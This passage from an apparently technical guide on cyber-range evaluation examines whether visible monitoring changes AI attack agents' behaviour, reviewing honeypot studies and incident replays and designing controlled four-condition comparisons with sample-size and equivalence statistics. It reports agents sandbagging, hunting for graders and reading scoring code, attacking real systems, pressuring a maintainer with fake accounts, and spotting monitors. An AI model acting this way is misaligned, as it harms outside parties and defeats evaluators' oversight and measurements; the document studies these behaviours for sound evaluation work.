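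| Deliberate underperformance | It finds a working password and does not use it | Capability looks lower than it is |
| Searching for the grader | It looks for the scoring program or the stored answer | A higher score without the matching skill |
| Recklessness | It breaks its instructions because "it is only a simulation" | More steps and more alerts; the agent looks more dangerous than it would be on a network it took for real |
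| No change | It carries on | None from noticing, although overhead may still matter |

Opposite reactions to monitoring can cancel out in the success rate. Suppose agents complete the attack in 40 of 100 runs without a visible recorder. When the recorder is visible, six agents that would have succeeded refuse, and six that would have failed find the stored answer. The success rate is still 40%, but the recorder has changed the outcome of 12 runs. To detect such changes, it helps to count refusals, skipped hosts and searches for the grader separately.

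The transcripts also set an upper limit on the effect. If the log forwarder's name appeared in the model's input in 12 of 40 runs, noticing it can have changed at most 12 results, or 30 percentage points of the success rate. The true effect is probably far smaller, because many agents will ignore the name.

Comparing those 12 runs with the other 28 would give a misleading estimate of the effect. An agent that gets further into the network sees more machines, and with them more recorders, so the 12 runs would probably have higher scores even if no agent reacted to the recorders. An agent that refuses in its first minute never reaches the file server, so its run is among the 28.

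### Attackers facing decoys

The closest experiments put AI attackers in front of honeypots and planted passwords. *Rouxii* (2026) compares an automated attacker that knows about honeypots with the same attacker without that knowledge. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, gave an attacking agent tools for detecting them. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, planted a false access key where a real one had leaked. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, added decoys to vulnerable web applications. The agents differed in how much they knew about the deception:

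| Study | Attacker | What the agent knew | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rouxii* | The Rouxii penetration-testing system | One version received clues for spotting honeypots and ways to sabotage them; the other received neither | The two versions |
| Xie and colleagues | An agent running OpenAI's o3-mini | It had honeypot detectors | Targets chosen with the detectors, at random, or with an equal budget for each |
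| Ghifiardi | Two small models, with 4 and 9.7 billion parameters | Nothing about decoys | In the main study: a leaked key, no key, or a planted key |
| Roh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, and the attack framework ARTEX running DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Not whether decoys were present, but its instructions urged scepticism about convenient shortcuts | No decoys, or one of two decoy systems |

Attackers recognise honeypots far more often when told what to look for. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind AI attacks, reports that Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt contained specific clues, and in 19% when it did not. These figures don't show how often it mistook a real machine for a honeypot. The evaluation also measured recognition rather than skill at breaking in, so the 78-point gap is not a change in attack success. In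 a range, an agent's instructions can therefore matter as much as what is on the machines. An agent may notice monitoring far more often if its prompt describes typical monitoring tools than if the prompt is neutral.

Xie and colleagues went a step further and measured what recognition does to the choice of targets. Their test network had 20 hosts: eight honeypots and 12 real machines with known weaknesses. Before the agent attacked a host, a detector gave it a score b between 0 and 1 for how genuine it looked. The system rejected hosts that the detector classed as honeypots and ranked the others, starting from this value:

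r = b × V − (1 − b) × P

V is the severity of the host's known weakness, from 0 to 1, and P is a penalty for entering a honeypot, which the researchers set at 0.438. The system then subtracted an amount for the money it had already spent on that host.

Suppose a file server has a severe weakness (V = 0.9) and looks genuine (b = 0.8). Its value is 0.63. If something suspicious lowers b to 0.5, its value drops to 0.23, and it now ranks below a less vulnerable machine with V = 0.5 and b = 0.8, whose value is 0.31. An agent that reasoned this way could put off attacking a server because of a recorder, and the time limit might end the run before the agent returned to that server.

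The detector rejected half of the honeypots and none of the real machines. With a $2 budget for the model's computing costs, the agent that used the detector spent money on 27% of the honeypots that had passed the screening, compared with 41% when it chose hosts at random and 63% when every host got an equal budget. At that budget, it broke into no more real machines with the detector than it did choosing at random. With $5, it confirmed an average of 3.66 real machines per run with the detector, compared with 2.33 for random choice and 3.00 for equal budgets. Each combination had only three runs, so these averages correspond to totals of about 11, 7 and 9 machines.

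Recognition changed both target choice and success in this experiment, but the researchers had programmed the system to avoid suspicious hosts. The result suggests how avoidance could affect a score, though it doesn't show that an agent would avoid a host without such a rule.

### Agents without a detector

Agents with no warning showed little sign of avoiding traps. In Ghifiardi's main study, the 4-billion-parameter model attacked a mock database in 60 sessions, 20 in each of three conditions. When a debugging page leaked the real key, the model exported the protected records in all 20 sessions. It never exported them when the page was missing or when the page offered a planted key. The model used the planted key in 19 of the 20 sessions where it was offered, and in the remaining session it tried a key that the system did not recognise.

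Without the missing-page condition, the planted key would seem to have prevented 20 thefts, although closing the leak was enough to prevent them. A similar mistake is possible in a range if installing a recorder also updates a vulnerable program or changes a firewall rule. The attack may then fail because of that change rather than because the agent was being watched.

In an earlier trial by Ghifiardi, the 9.7-billion-parameter model ignored every decoy and took the real key in six requests. This doesn't show that it was avoiding the decoys, because it had a working route beside them and no need to explore them. There was also only one session with each of the two decoy set-ups. Both models were small, and a larger one might be more suspicious. The target was artificial, and in the main study the task told the model which pages to examine.

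Roh and colleagues tested stronger attackers on 40 real applications. Opus 4.8 broke into 26 without decoys and 5 with their basic set of decoys in place. ARTEX broke into 20 without decoys and none with them, although nine of its runs with decoys were invalid. On 20 new applications, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to none.

These reductions don't mean that the agents became cautious. Once an agent touched a decoy or attacked a spot that the defender had marked as risky, a router sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. In about half of ARTEX's runs with decoys, its attack worked on the copy. An evaluator who checked only whether the real application had survived could easily have mistaken this redirection for caution. Timing also differed in the decoy conditions, where deceptive answers arrived two to four seconds late and ARTEX had 25 minutes instead of 20.

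In its written reports, ARTEX presented a planted secret as genuine on 30 of the 120 tasks with decoys. In five of those reports, it correctly labelled another item as a decoy, so an agent can recognise one decoy and still trust another. Roh and colleagues relate this to earlier questionnaire research, in which agents chose to keep acting on traps they had already identified.

Both agents had instructions to be sceptical, and Opus 4.8 was also asked to note any decoys it saw. The agents had these instructions even in the runs without decoys, so the study cannot show how much difference the instructions made.

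### Why a recorded server is not a honeypot

These studies provide limited evidence about the effects of instrumentation, because a honeypot is a target as well as a recorder. An attacker has a practical reason to leave a honeypot, since it contains nothing useful. The file server in the ten-host range contains data that the agent needs, so skipping it because of a log forwarder would mean giving up part of the task. Avoidance should therefore be less common there than in an experiment with honeypots.

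The exception would be an agent that mistakes the monitored server for a honeypot. A server with few old files, no past logins and an unfamiliar monitoring program might well look like one. The lack of past use could then matter more than the monitoring program, and removing the program might not change the agent's decision.

Honeypots differ from real machines in many ways besides recording, such as imitation services and false data, so the recording may not be why an agent treats one differently. An agent can also recognise a honeypot or find a recorder without realising that it is being tested.

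### Models told that they were in a simulation

A visible sign of a test might make an agent careless. The evidence comes mainly from incidents in which agents attacked real systems during cyber tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, covering seven runs by four Claude models. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

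Anthropic had at first suggested that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. After further analysis, the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of Claude's own statements. Three of the incidents, which Anthropic studied in depth, turned out quite differently:

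- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the run from several points with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
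- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript, however, the model continued the attack in most cases.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked significantly less often.

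The Opus 4.7 case shows that an agent can attack a real system without first deciding that the system is simulated. The Mythos 5 case suggests that weakening a stated belief may not change the behaviour it seems to explain. So when an agent remarks that "this is only a range", the remark is poor evidence that whatever prompted it, such as a certificate with the evaluator's name on it, also caused the agent's next action.

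Anthropic also varied whether Mythos 5 thought anyone was watching, but only while questioning it about the incident. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This gives evaluators another reason to be careful with answers they collect after a run, but the test did not examine whether perceived observation changes the attack itself.

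### Replaying AISI's July incident

AISI's July test, in which agents had internet access by design, was a more systematic experiment. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. In the most serious case, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

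To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. They started from the summary of earlier work that the harness had given the model shortly before it submitted the code. They removed wording that misleadingly called real people simulated, then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, such as a statement that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another model made up the tools' output. They ran each of nine versions 25 times and counted both preparing an attack and carrying one out.

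Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. There were only 25 runs with all 16, so the true rate could be as low as about 86%, but there was no sign of a decline. When the researchers asked the model directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the task, yet its behaviour did not change. Likewise, if an evaluator asks an agent whether a recorder would affect its attack, the answer may be sensible and still fail to predict what the agent does.

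An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better. When the summary also had a section with that instruction, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Other models were less persistent even without the instruction. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replay, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models in 0 to 13%. An observer effect measured in one model may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect in another.

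The AISI replay also contained a sign of monitoring, although the researchers were not studying it. The model's summary listed a log server among the systems it must leave alone, so Mythos 5 continued its attack with a reminder in its notes that the range collected logs. All nine versions included this line, leaving no version without it for comparison, so its effect is unknown. It could have made the model a little more careful, convinced it that the whole setting was an exercise, or done nothing.

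Mythos 5 sometimes drew conclusions from ordinary network records too. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it often cited the range's record of recent address lookups. It took regular lookups of common services as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, though the lookups showed no link to the maintainer. A recorder that contacts its collection server every minute might lead an agent to a similar mistake. The monitoring would then have caused the mistake even if the agent never recognised the recorder.

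### Different suspicions can pull in opposite directions

An agent that suspects it is being tested may also suspect a particular kind of test. If it thinks the network is simulated, it may conclude that nothing it does can hurt anyone. If it thinks the evaluator is testing its conduct, it has a reason to behave well.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a pattern that fits this distinction when they tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, and mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2%. Three newer Claude models tried to deliver such code in 0–1% of runs and mentioned a possible test much more often. The researchers couldn't tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising this kind of test. The models also differ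 in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion.

GPT-6 Astra's results are even harder to interpret. In 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tools' output was fabricated, and in 32% it attempted to deliver malicious code. In a separate report on this model, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) say that awareness of the simulation may have driven some of the attacks. To find out how many, they would have needed a comparison in which the model did not recognise the simulation.

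The researchers did change the prompt, which originally listed the networks that the model could attack. When they added that anything not listed was out of scope, unsanctioned attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). The drop may be smaller elsewhere, because they used the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour in early tests. It is still large enough that evaluators should avoid changing the prompt along with the instrumentation. For example, if only the recorded runs include a rule against touching the log server, that rule could account for any difference in behaviour.

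An agent that sees "AI Safety Evaluation" on a certificate might infer that its conduct is being tested and could refuse the task, while one that sees "Cyber Range 4" might infer that it is in a harmless simulation and could act recklessly. An audit that classifies both names simply as signs of a test would miss this difference.

### Looking for the grader

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to their tasks. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) reproduced four stages of the incident in small simulated environments, using publicly available models and 64 runs per stage.

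One task asked the agent to complete a spreadsheet of blood tests from online files, but the agent had no internet access. In one run, the model GLM 5.2 concluded that somebody had built the task to test its abilities, and this encouraged it to try methods outside its instructions. But Slocum and colleagues doubt that awareness was the main cause of the cheating. Agents attempted to cheat in close to 100% of runs overall, so there was little difference between runs for awareness to explain. When agents suspected a test, they most often thought it was about honesty and whether they would invent the missing data.

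The impossible task was also an obvious reason for suspicion. To attribute recklessness to instrumentation, an evaluator would have to keep the task the same and show that recklessness is more common when the recorder is visible.

Another stage is a clearer example of an evaluation's equipment changing behaviour. The task required a missing file, and the researchers wanted to see whether agents would ask other agents for it. Some agents exploited a flaw in the service that hosted the environment, downloaded its source code and read how the scoring worked. They inferred that posting a request for help would raise their score, so they posted one, even though this was the misbehaviour the researchers were trying to measure.

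A recorder can reveal information similar to what scoring code reveals. The file server's recorder in the earlier audit had a settings file that mentioned the stages of the planned attack. An agent that opened it could follow the plan instead of finding its own way, and would then score higher than its skill deserved. This effect depends more on the file's content than on the agent's reaction to being watched, so an evaluator can check for it fairly directly by looking for steps that the agent had no reason to take before reading the file.

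Slocum and colleagues left out the runs in which agents had read the scoring code. This avoids an obvious distortion, but it also removes agents that were unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, and in a cyber range those may be the most capable attackers. An evaluator who excludes such runs should report how many there were and give the results with and without them.

### The gap in direct evidence

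None of these studies changed only the instrumentation of a range and then measured the attack. The honeypot experiments changed the targets or what the agent knew about them. The replays changed what the agent knew about its victims or what it was allowed to do. In the AgentSpy experiment, Bühler and colleagues switched recorders on and off, but they compared only how long the agents took.

The evidence is also stronger for some reactions than for others. Slocum and colleagues observed agents searching for the grader, and Xie and colleagues measured avoidance that they had built into their system. Agents acted recklessly in several incidents, but the causes are disputed. None of the experiments measured whether an agent becomes quieter or holds back its abilities when it finds a recorder. Both reactions are plausible but would be hard to spot in a single run, because a slow scan or an unused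 password could also result from ordinary caution or a mistake.

An evaluator can still use the transcripts to calculate a particular sign's ceiling, such as the 30 points in the earlier example. To turn that ceiling into an estimate, the evaluator needs to know how often an agent that sees the sign acts differently because of it. The evaluator can't take that rate from these studies and has to measure it with a controlled comparison on the range itself.

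## Running a controlled comparison with and without instrumentation

In a controlled comparison, an evaluator runs the same agent many times on the same range, changing only the instrumentation and randomly assigning it to some of the runs. The simplest version compares runs with and without a recorder. If the solve rate (the share of runs in which the agent reaches the final goal) is lower with the recorder, the evaluator can't tell from this version whether the agent lost time or reacted to something it saw. A comparison with four conditions can separate these two causes.

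### The four conditions

| Condition | Slower machines? | Visible signs of a recorder? | How the evaluator produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | No | No recorder inside the machines |
| Slow | Yes | No | The hypervisor limits each machine's processor and disk |
| Visible | No | Yes | Inert stand-ins copy the parts of the recorder that an agent could see |
| Both | Yes | Yes | The same limits and stand-ins together |

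For the Slow condition, the evaluator first measures the real recorder's overhead with scripted workloads. A processor limit alone would imitate this overhead poorly, because recorders slow some kinds of work, such as creating files, much more than others. The evaluator adjusts the processor and disk limits separately until a scan, a file search and a script that starts many processes each take about as long as they do with the recorder. The slowest runs of each workload should match too, since they cause timeouts. The limits should be set in the hypervisor, because a throttling program inside the machine would be visible to the agent.

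A stand-in is a program that has the recorder's name, folder, settings file and user account but does almost nothing. On the file server in the ten-host range, the stand-ins would imitate the logging program and the log forwarder, and would keep a connection to the collection server open by sending small amounts of meaningless data. The evaluator then repeats the audit to check that it finds the same visible signs as with the real recorder. Some differences will remain. An agent that opens the stand-in's output will find little in it, and a real recorder with administrator rights may have an exploitable flaw that the stand-in lacks.

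The safer plan is to use the limits and stand-ins for all the main runs, including the Both condition, and add a smaller batch with the real recorder as a check. If the Both condition used the real recorder instead, a surprising result could come from either the combination of delay and visible signs or a poor imitation of the recorder in the other conditions. Any security product in the range should have blocking switched off throughout, because these four conditions do not test for interference.

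A few extra runs can show whether agents react to monitoring or just to an unfamiliar program. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), a study of debates between language models, changed only the part of the prompt that described who was observing. One condition used the same words about monitoring but negated them, to separate the effect of the words from the effect of being monitored. A similar test in a range could use an equally unfamiliar program with no monitoring purpose, such as a tool that lists installed software. If agents avoid a machine with that program as often as they avoid one with the recorder, the recorder's purpose is probably not the reason.

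### What stays the same

The evaluator needs to record all four conditions in the same way, with a transcript and a record made outside the guest machines, such as packets copied at the virtual switch. Otherwise, the evaluator would be scoring the conditions by different methods.

So even the agents in the Plain condition are under observation. The design can measure the added effect of the instrumentation that varies, but not the effect of observation itself. If a model attacks more cautiously because it assumes somebody will read everything it writes, it will do so in all four conditions, and the comparison will show no difference. Nor will the comparison show the effect of any suspicion that comes from the task itself.

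The model, prompt, tools, time limits and disk images must also stay the same. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a software package for such experiments. The researcher defines a baseline and writes each condition as a change to it, and TRACE can generate the combinations of several changes automatically. Each run starts in a fresh workspace, and the agent cannot see the extension that logs its activity. Hagar used TRACE to test how stored notes about a user affect which sources six models cite. The search results were fixed in advance, so the search engine could not cause a difference in citations. TRACE works on one agent's workspace and would not install anything on ten machines, but its written list of changes is worth copying because it lets a reader see whether the recorded runs also had, for example, a newer version of a vulnerable program.

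The evaluator should alternate the conditions, as in the overhead benchmark. Blocks of four runs work well, with one run of each condition in random order, all on the same day and the same type of physical host.

A null test and a positive control can show whether the experiment works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method by Kaplan that used both. A null test compares two samples of the same model, which should show no difference. A positive control makes a change with a known effect, which the experiment should detect. For a range, the null test could compare two random halves of the Plain runs, and the positive control could slow the machines so much that several steps are certain to time out. If the solve rate still doesn't fall, the scoring is probably broken.

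### Choosing what to measure

| Outcome | Where the data come from | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | A secret that the agent must find and submit to the harness | Each run gives only a yes or a no |
| Steps reached | Transcript and copied packets | Many runs may stop at the same hard step |
| Time | The harness's clock, with waiting for commands counted separately | Every run that reaches the limit has the same total |
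| Commands used | Transcript | Scripts may hide what they run |
| Attempts to read, change or delete logs | Transcript | Plain and Slow have no recorder to attack |
| Statements of awareness | Transcript | Remarks about monitoring and remarks about a test need separate counts |

The number of steps an agent reaches is usually more informative than the solve rate, especially if few runs finish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores AISI's range The Last Ones this way, grouping its 32 steps into nine milestones. But neither measure shows how an agent reached its goal. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test, and found six in which the agent had read the files used to grade it.

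Comparing attempts to tamper with logs requires care because the logs agents can target differ between conditions. An agent in the Plain condition cannot delete the recorder's files, so the count will be higher in the Visible condition as soon as one agent touches them. A fair comparison counts only attempts on ordinary system logs, which exist in all four conditions. The evaluator can report attempts on the stand-ins separately.

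Whoever judges the agents' remarks should not know which condition a transcript came from. This is difficult when a remark names the recorder, but the evaluator can at least replace the name with a neutral label. Refusals and crashes should stay in the results as failed runs, because dropping them could hide an effect of the instrumentation.

Comparing six outcomes in each of three conditions against Plain takes 18 tests. If the tests were independent and the instrumentation had no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be about 60%. The evaluator should therefore choose one main outcome in advance. For the others, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, applies Holm's correction, which for 18 tests requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/18, the next below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails.

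### Measuring how similar two runs are

Agents can reach the same score by very different attacks. Bühler and colleagues compare runs by three types of resource: the commands an agent ran, the files it read or wrote, and the hosts it contacted. They count each resource and divide by the total for its type, which gives a share. For two runs a and b and one type T, the similarity is:

sim_T(a, b) = Σ min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(p_a(r), p_b(r))

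Here p_a(r) is the share of resource r in run a, or zero if run a did not use it, and the sums cover every resource that appears in either run. The result is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the runs share no resources. The similarity of two runs is the average of this result over the three types, and the similarity of a set of runs is the average over all its pairs. With one of the paper's models, sets of three runs on the same task averaged 0.60, and sets that mixed in runs on a very different task averaged 0.30.

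A small invented example, using commands only, shows how the measure could compare two of the four conditions:

| Run | nmap (scans a network) | curl (fetches web data) | python3 (runs Python code) | tail (prints the end of a file) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 1 | 8 (20%) | 20 (50%) | 12 (30%) | 0 |
| Plain 2 | 6 (30%) | 8 (40%) | 6 (30%) | 0 |
| Visible 1 | 3 (10%) | 12 (40%) | 6 (20%) | 9 (30%) |
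| Visible 2 | 10 (20%) | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) | 10 (20%) |

For the two Plain runs, the smaller shares add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the larger ones to 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the similarity is 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82. The two Visible runs also score 0.82. The four pairs that combine a Plain run with a Visible run score 0.54, 0.67, 0.54 and 0.67, an average of 0.60. Average similarity is therefore 0.22 higher within a condition than across conditions. The table also shows that only the agents in the Visible condition used `tail`, perhaps to read logs.

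Four runs are far too few to show that this gap is real. A permutation test checks the gap by shuffling the condition labels and recalculating it each time. Four runs can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so if instrumentation had no effect, the true split would still have the largest gap one time in three. With ten runs in each condition, there are 92,378 possible splits. If the runs took place in blocks, the evaluator should shuffle labels only within each block.

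The measure uses shares, so an agent that does the same things at half the speed, or in a different order, gets a similarity of 1. An agent that slows its scans to avoid attention could look unchanged. The stand-ins can also lower the similarity without any change in behaviour, because a search through every folder will now also read their files. The evaluator should leave those files out of the calculation.

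Bühler and colleagues collect their data with auditd inside the virtual machine, which the Plain condition rules out. In the ten-host range, the evaluator could take the commands from the transcript and the hosts from the copied packets, but would have to leave out files or include only those named in the transcript.

### How many runs are needed

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of runs needed in each condition is about:

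n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The solve rates in the two conditions are p₁ and p₂, and 1.96 and 0.84 again set the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a general form of this formula for clinical trials. To detect a fall from 50% to 40%, the evaluator needs:

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385 runs per condition

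The number rises quickly as the effect gets smaller:

| Solve rate falls from 50% to | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 20% | 36 |
| 30% | 91 |
| 40% | 385 |
| 45% | about 1,560 |

Most range evaluations are much smaller. The study that scored The Last Ones by milestones used five runs. With five runs per condition, even a fall from five successes to two is not statistically significant. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs are enough to detect a 2-point improvement, but each of their runs averages over all the tasks in a coding benchmark, while a run in the ten-host range produces a single success or failure.

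Four conditions of 385 runs each make 1,540 runs. At four hours per run, with 20 copies of the range working at once, they would take about 13 days. The evaluator often needs only about half as many. If the slowdown has about the same effect with and without the stand-ins, the evaluator can pool Slow with Both and compare them with Plain and Visible. About 193 runs per condition then give 386 in each pooled group. Comparing Visible and Both with Plain and Slow measures the effect of visible signs from the same runs.

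Pooling assumes that the two causes don't strengthen or weaken each other, but an agent might ignore a slow server until it finds a recorder that seems to explain the delay. Detecting a 10-point interaction of this kind would take about 770 runs per condition, four times as many as for the pooled comparison.

Visible signs may also have a small average effect because many agents never come across them. If the log forwarder's name reaches the model in 30% of runs and changes the result in a tenth of those, the solve rate moves by only 3 percentage points. Detecting a fall from 50% to 47% takes about 4,350 runs per condition. Researchers could instead put the stand-ins on the first machine the agent enters, so that nearly every agent has a chance to see them. The experiment would then test a stronger exposure than agents get in the original range, and the report should say so.

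Using the number of steps an agent reaches as the main outcome may reduce the number of runs needed. If the step count has a standard deviation of 8, an invented but plausible value, detecting a loss of two steps takes about 250 runs per condition.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Suppose the evaluator makes 100 runs in each condition, and agents solve the range 50 times in Plain and 44 times in Visible. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point drop in the solve rate to an 8-point rise. As with the running times Bühler and colleagues measured, the lack of significance doesn't show that there is no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) proposes equivalence tests for such cases.

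The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then usually runs two one-sided tests to rule out larger differences in either direction. With a margin of 10 points, one test checks whether the true difference could be a loss of 10 points or more, and the other checks whether it could be a gain that large. If the evaluator can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, they can call the conditions equivalent within 10 points. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

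The ordinary test and the equivalence test can give any combination of answers. These invented results all use a margin of 10 points:

| Runs per condition | Solve rate, Plain and Visible | 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% and 44% | −20 to +8 | −18 to +6 | Undecided |
| 430 | 50% and 48% | −9 to +5 | −8 to +4 | Equivalent |
| 400 | 50% and 40% | −17 to −3 | −16 to −4 | A real difference that may exceed the margin |
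| 2,000 | 50% and 46% | −7 to −1 | −7 to −1 | A real difference, but inside the margin |

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the number of runs needed to show equivalence when the true difference is zero. For an 80% chance of success, it is:

n = 2σ² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

The margin is δ, and σ² is the variance of a single run's result, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a solve rate of 50%. With a margin of 10 points, this gives:

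0.5 × 8.56 / 0.01 ≈ 430 runs per condition

A 5-point margin would take four times as many, about 1,710. Some calculators give larger numbers. Stevenson's formula for equivalence trials, for example, uses 1.96 (for a 95% interval) instead of 1.645, which raises the number for a 10-point margin to about 525.

A real but harmless difference also makes equivalence harder to show. If the recorder truly lowers the solve rate by 5 points, 430 runs per condition give only about a 43% chance of showing that the loss is under 10 points.

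A small experiment can have almost no chance of showing that two conditions are equivalent. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two training runs each. The scores were within 0.006 of each other, inside the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the test did not establish equivalence. They calculated that it had only about a 3% chance of succeeding, and that the comparison would have needed 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical.

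Sample size also limits which margin is realistic. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutors with 530 dialogues per condition, all 15 pairs of conditions were equivalent within 10 points, but only three were equivalent within 5. The evaluator should not widen the margin after a disappointing result. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting it in advance, based on the smallest effect that would matter. For a cyber range, that could be the smallest change in solve rate that would alter a decision about releasing a model. The evaluator should also write down the reason for the margin. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used a margin of 10 points, but its archived materials contain no justification for that figure based on costs or statistical power.

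### Pairing by task and correlated runs

These numbers assume that every run is independent. If the evaluator has several ranges or tasks and runs each one in every condition, comparing results within each task removes the differences in difficulty between tasks. The number needed then falls to about:

n × (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured this correlation on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, with 64 runs per question. It ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. At those values, the 385 runs needed per condition would fall to about 270 and 90 respectively, if the instrumentation doesn't change which tasks are hard.

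Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no results. It uses only the pairs in which the two results differ. Suppose there are 200 pairs on different tasks, of which agents solve 40 only in Plain and 20 only in Visible. The test statistic is:

(|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20) = 6.0

This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The test requires the evaluator to know which runs belong together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) could not use it because the researchers had kept each task's result in each condition but had not linked the results. Recording a task number and a block number for every run avoids this problem.

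Repeating the same few tasks has the opposite effect, because repeats tell the evaluator less about other tasks than new tasks would. Stevenson describes the same problem with animals from one herd, and corrects for it by multiplying the sample size by a design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

In this formula, b is the number of repeats per task. For paired results, ρ is the correlation between differences from the same task, which is high if a recorder consistently lowers scores on some tasks and not on others. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated its comparison 13 times on each of 36 programming tasks, for 468 pairs per model. The design effect was between 2.4 and 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome, so the 468 pairs gave about as much information as 38 to 195 independent pairs.

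An evaluator who runs the ten-host range 430 times in each condition can draw a conclusion about that range without this correction, but the result may not apply to another network. Adding ranges supports a broader conclusion better than adding repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, if the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% smaller than 400 runs over ten tasks. That calculation is for a single average score. When measuring the effect of a recorder, the gain from adding ranges depends on how much the effect varies between them.

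Ranges are expensive to build, which limits how far evaluators can follow this advice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, which is feasible when each one is a short question but not when each one is a network of ten machines. Most evaluators will have to settle for a precise answer about a few ranges.

### How a comparison can go wrong

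Some machines may be missing their recorder or stand-in. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested automated defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attack tool, not a language model, attacked the network for two hours at a time. Each machine was supposed to run a client for Wazuh, a monitoring system that sent alerts to the defenders and carried out their commands. One machine, flightlogs, ran without its client because of a technical mistake, and nobody noticed during any of the 134 attacks.

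Flightlogs was also where every attack started. The defenders couldn't see what happened on it, shut it down or cut it off, so they could never remove the attacker completely. Nyberg and colleagues had intended a scenario in which the defenders could. In the four-condition design, a missing stand-in on the first machine would make Visible more like Plain and shrink any difference between them.

A missing sensor is easy to overlook because a machine that sends no data looks like one where nothing is happening. The evaluator can detect it by triggering a harmless, known event on every machine at the start and end of each run and checking that the record arrives. This works for a real recorder, but for stand-ins and throttling the evaluator has to check from the hypervisor that the program is present and the limit is active. Nyberg and colleagues had assumed that the defenders' commands always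 took effect, but some failed, for example because Wazuh's queues were full.

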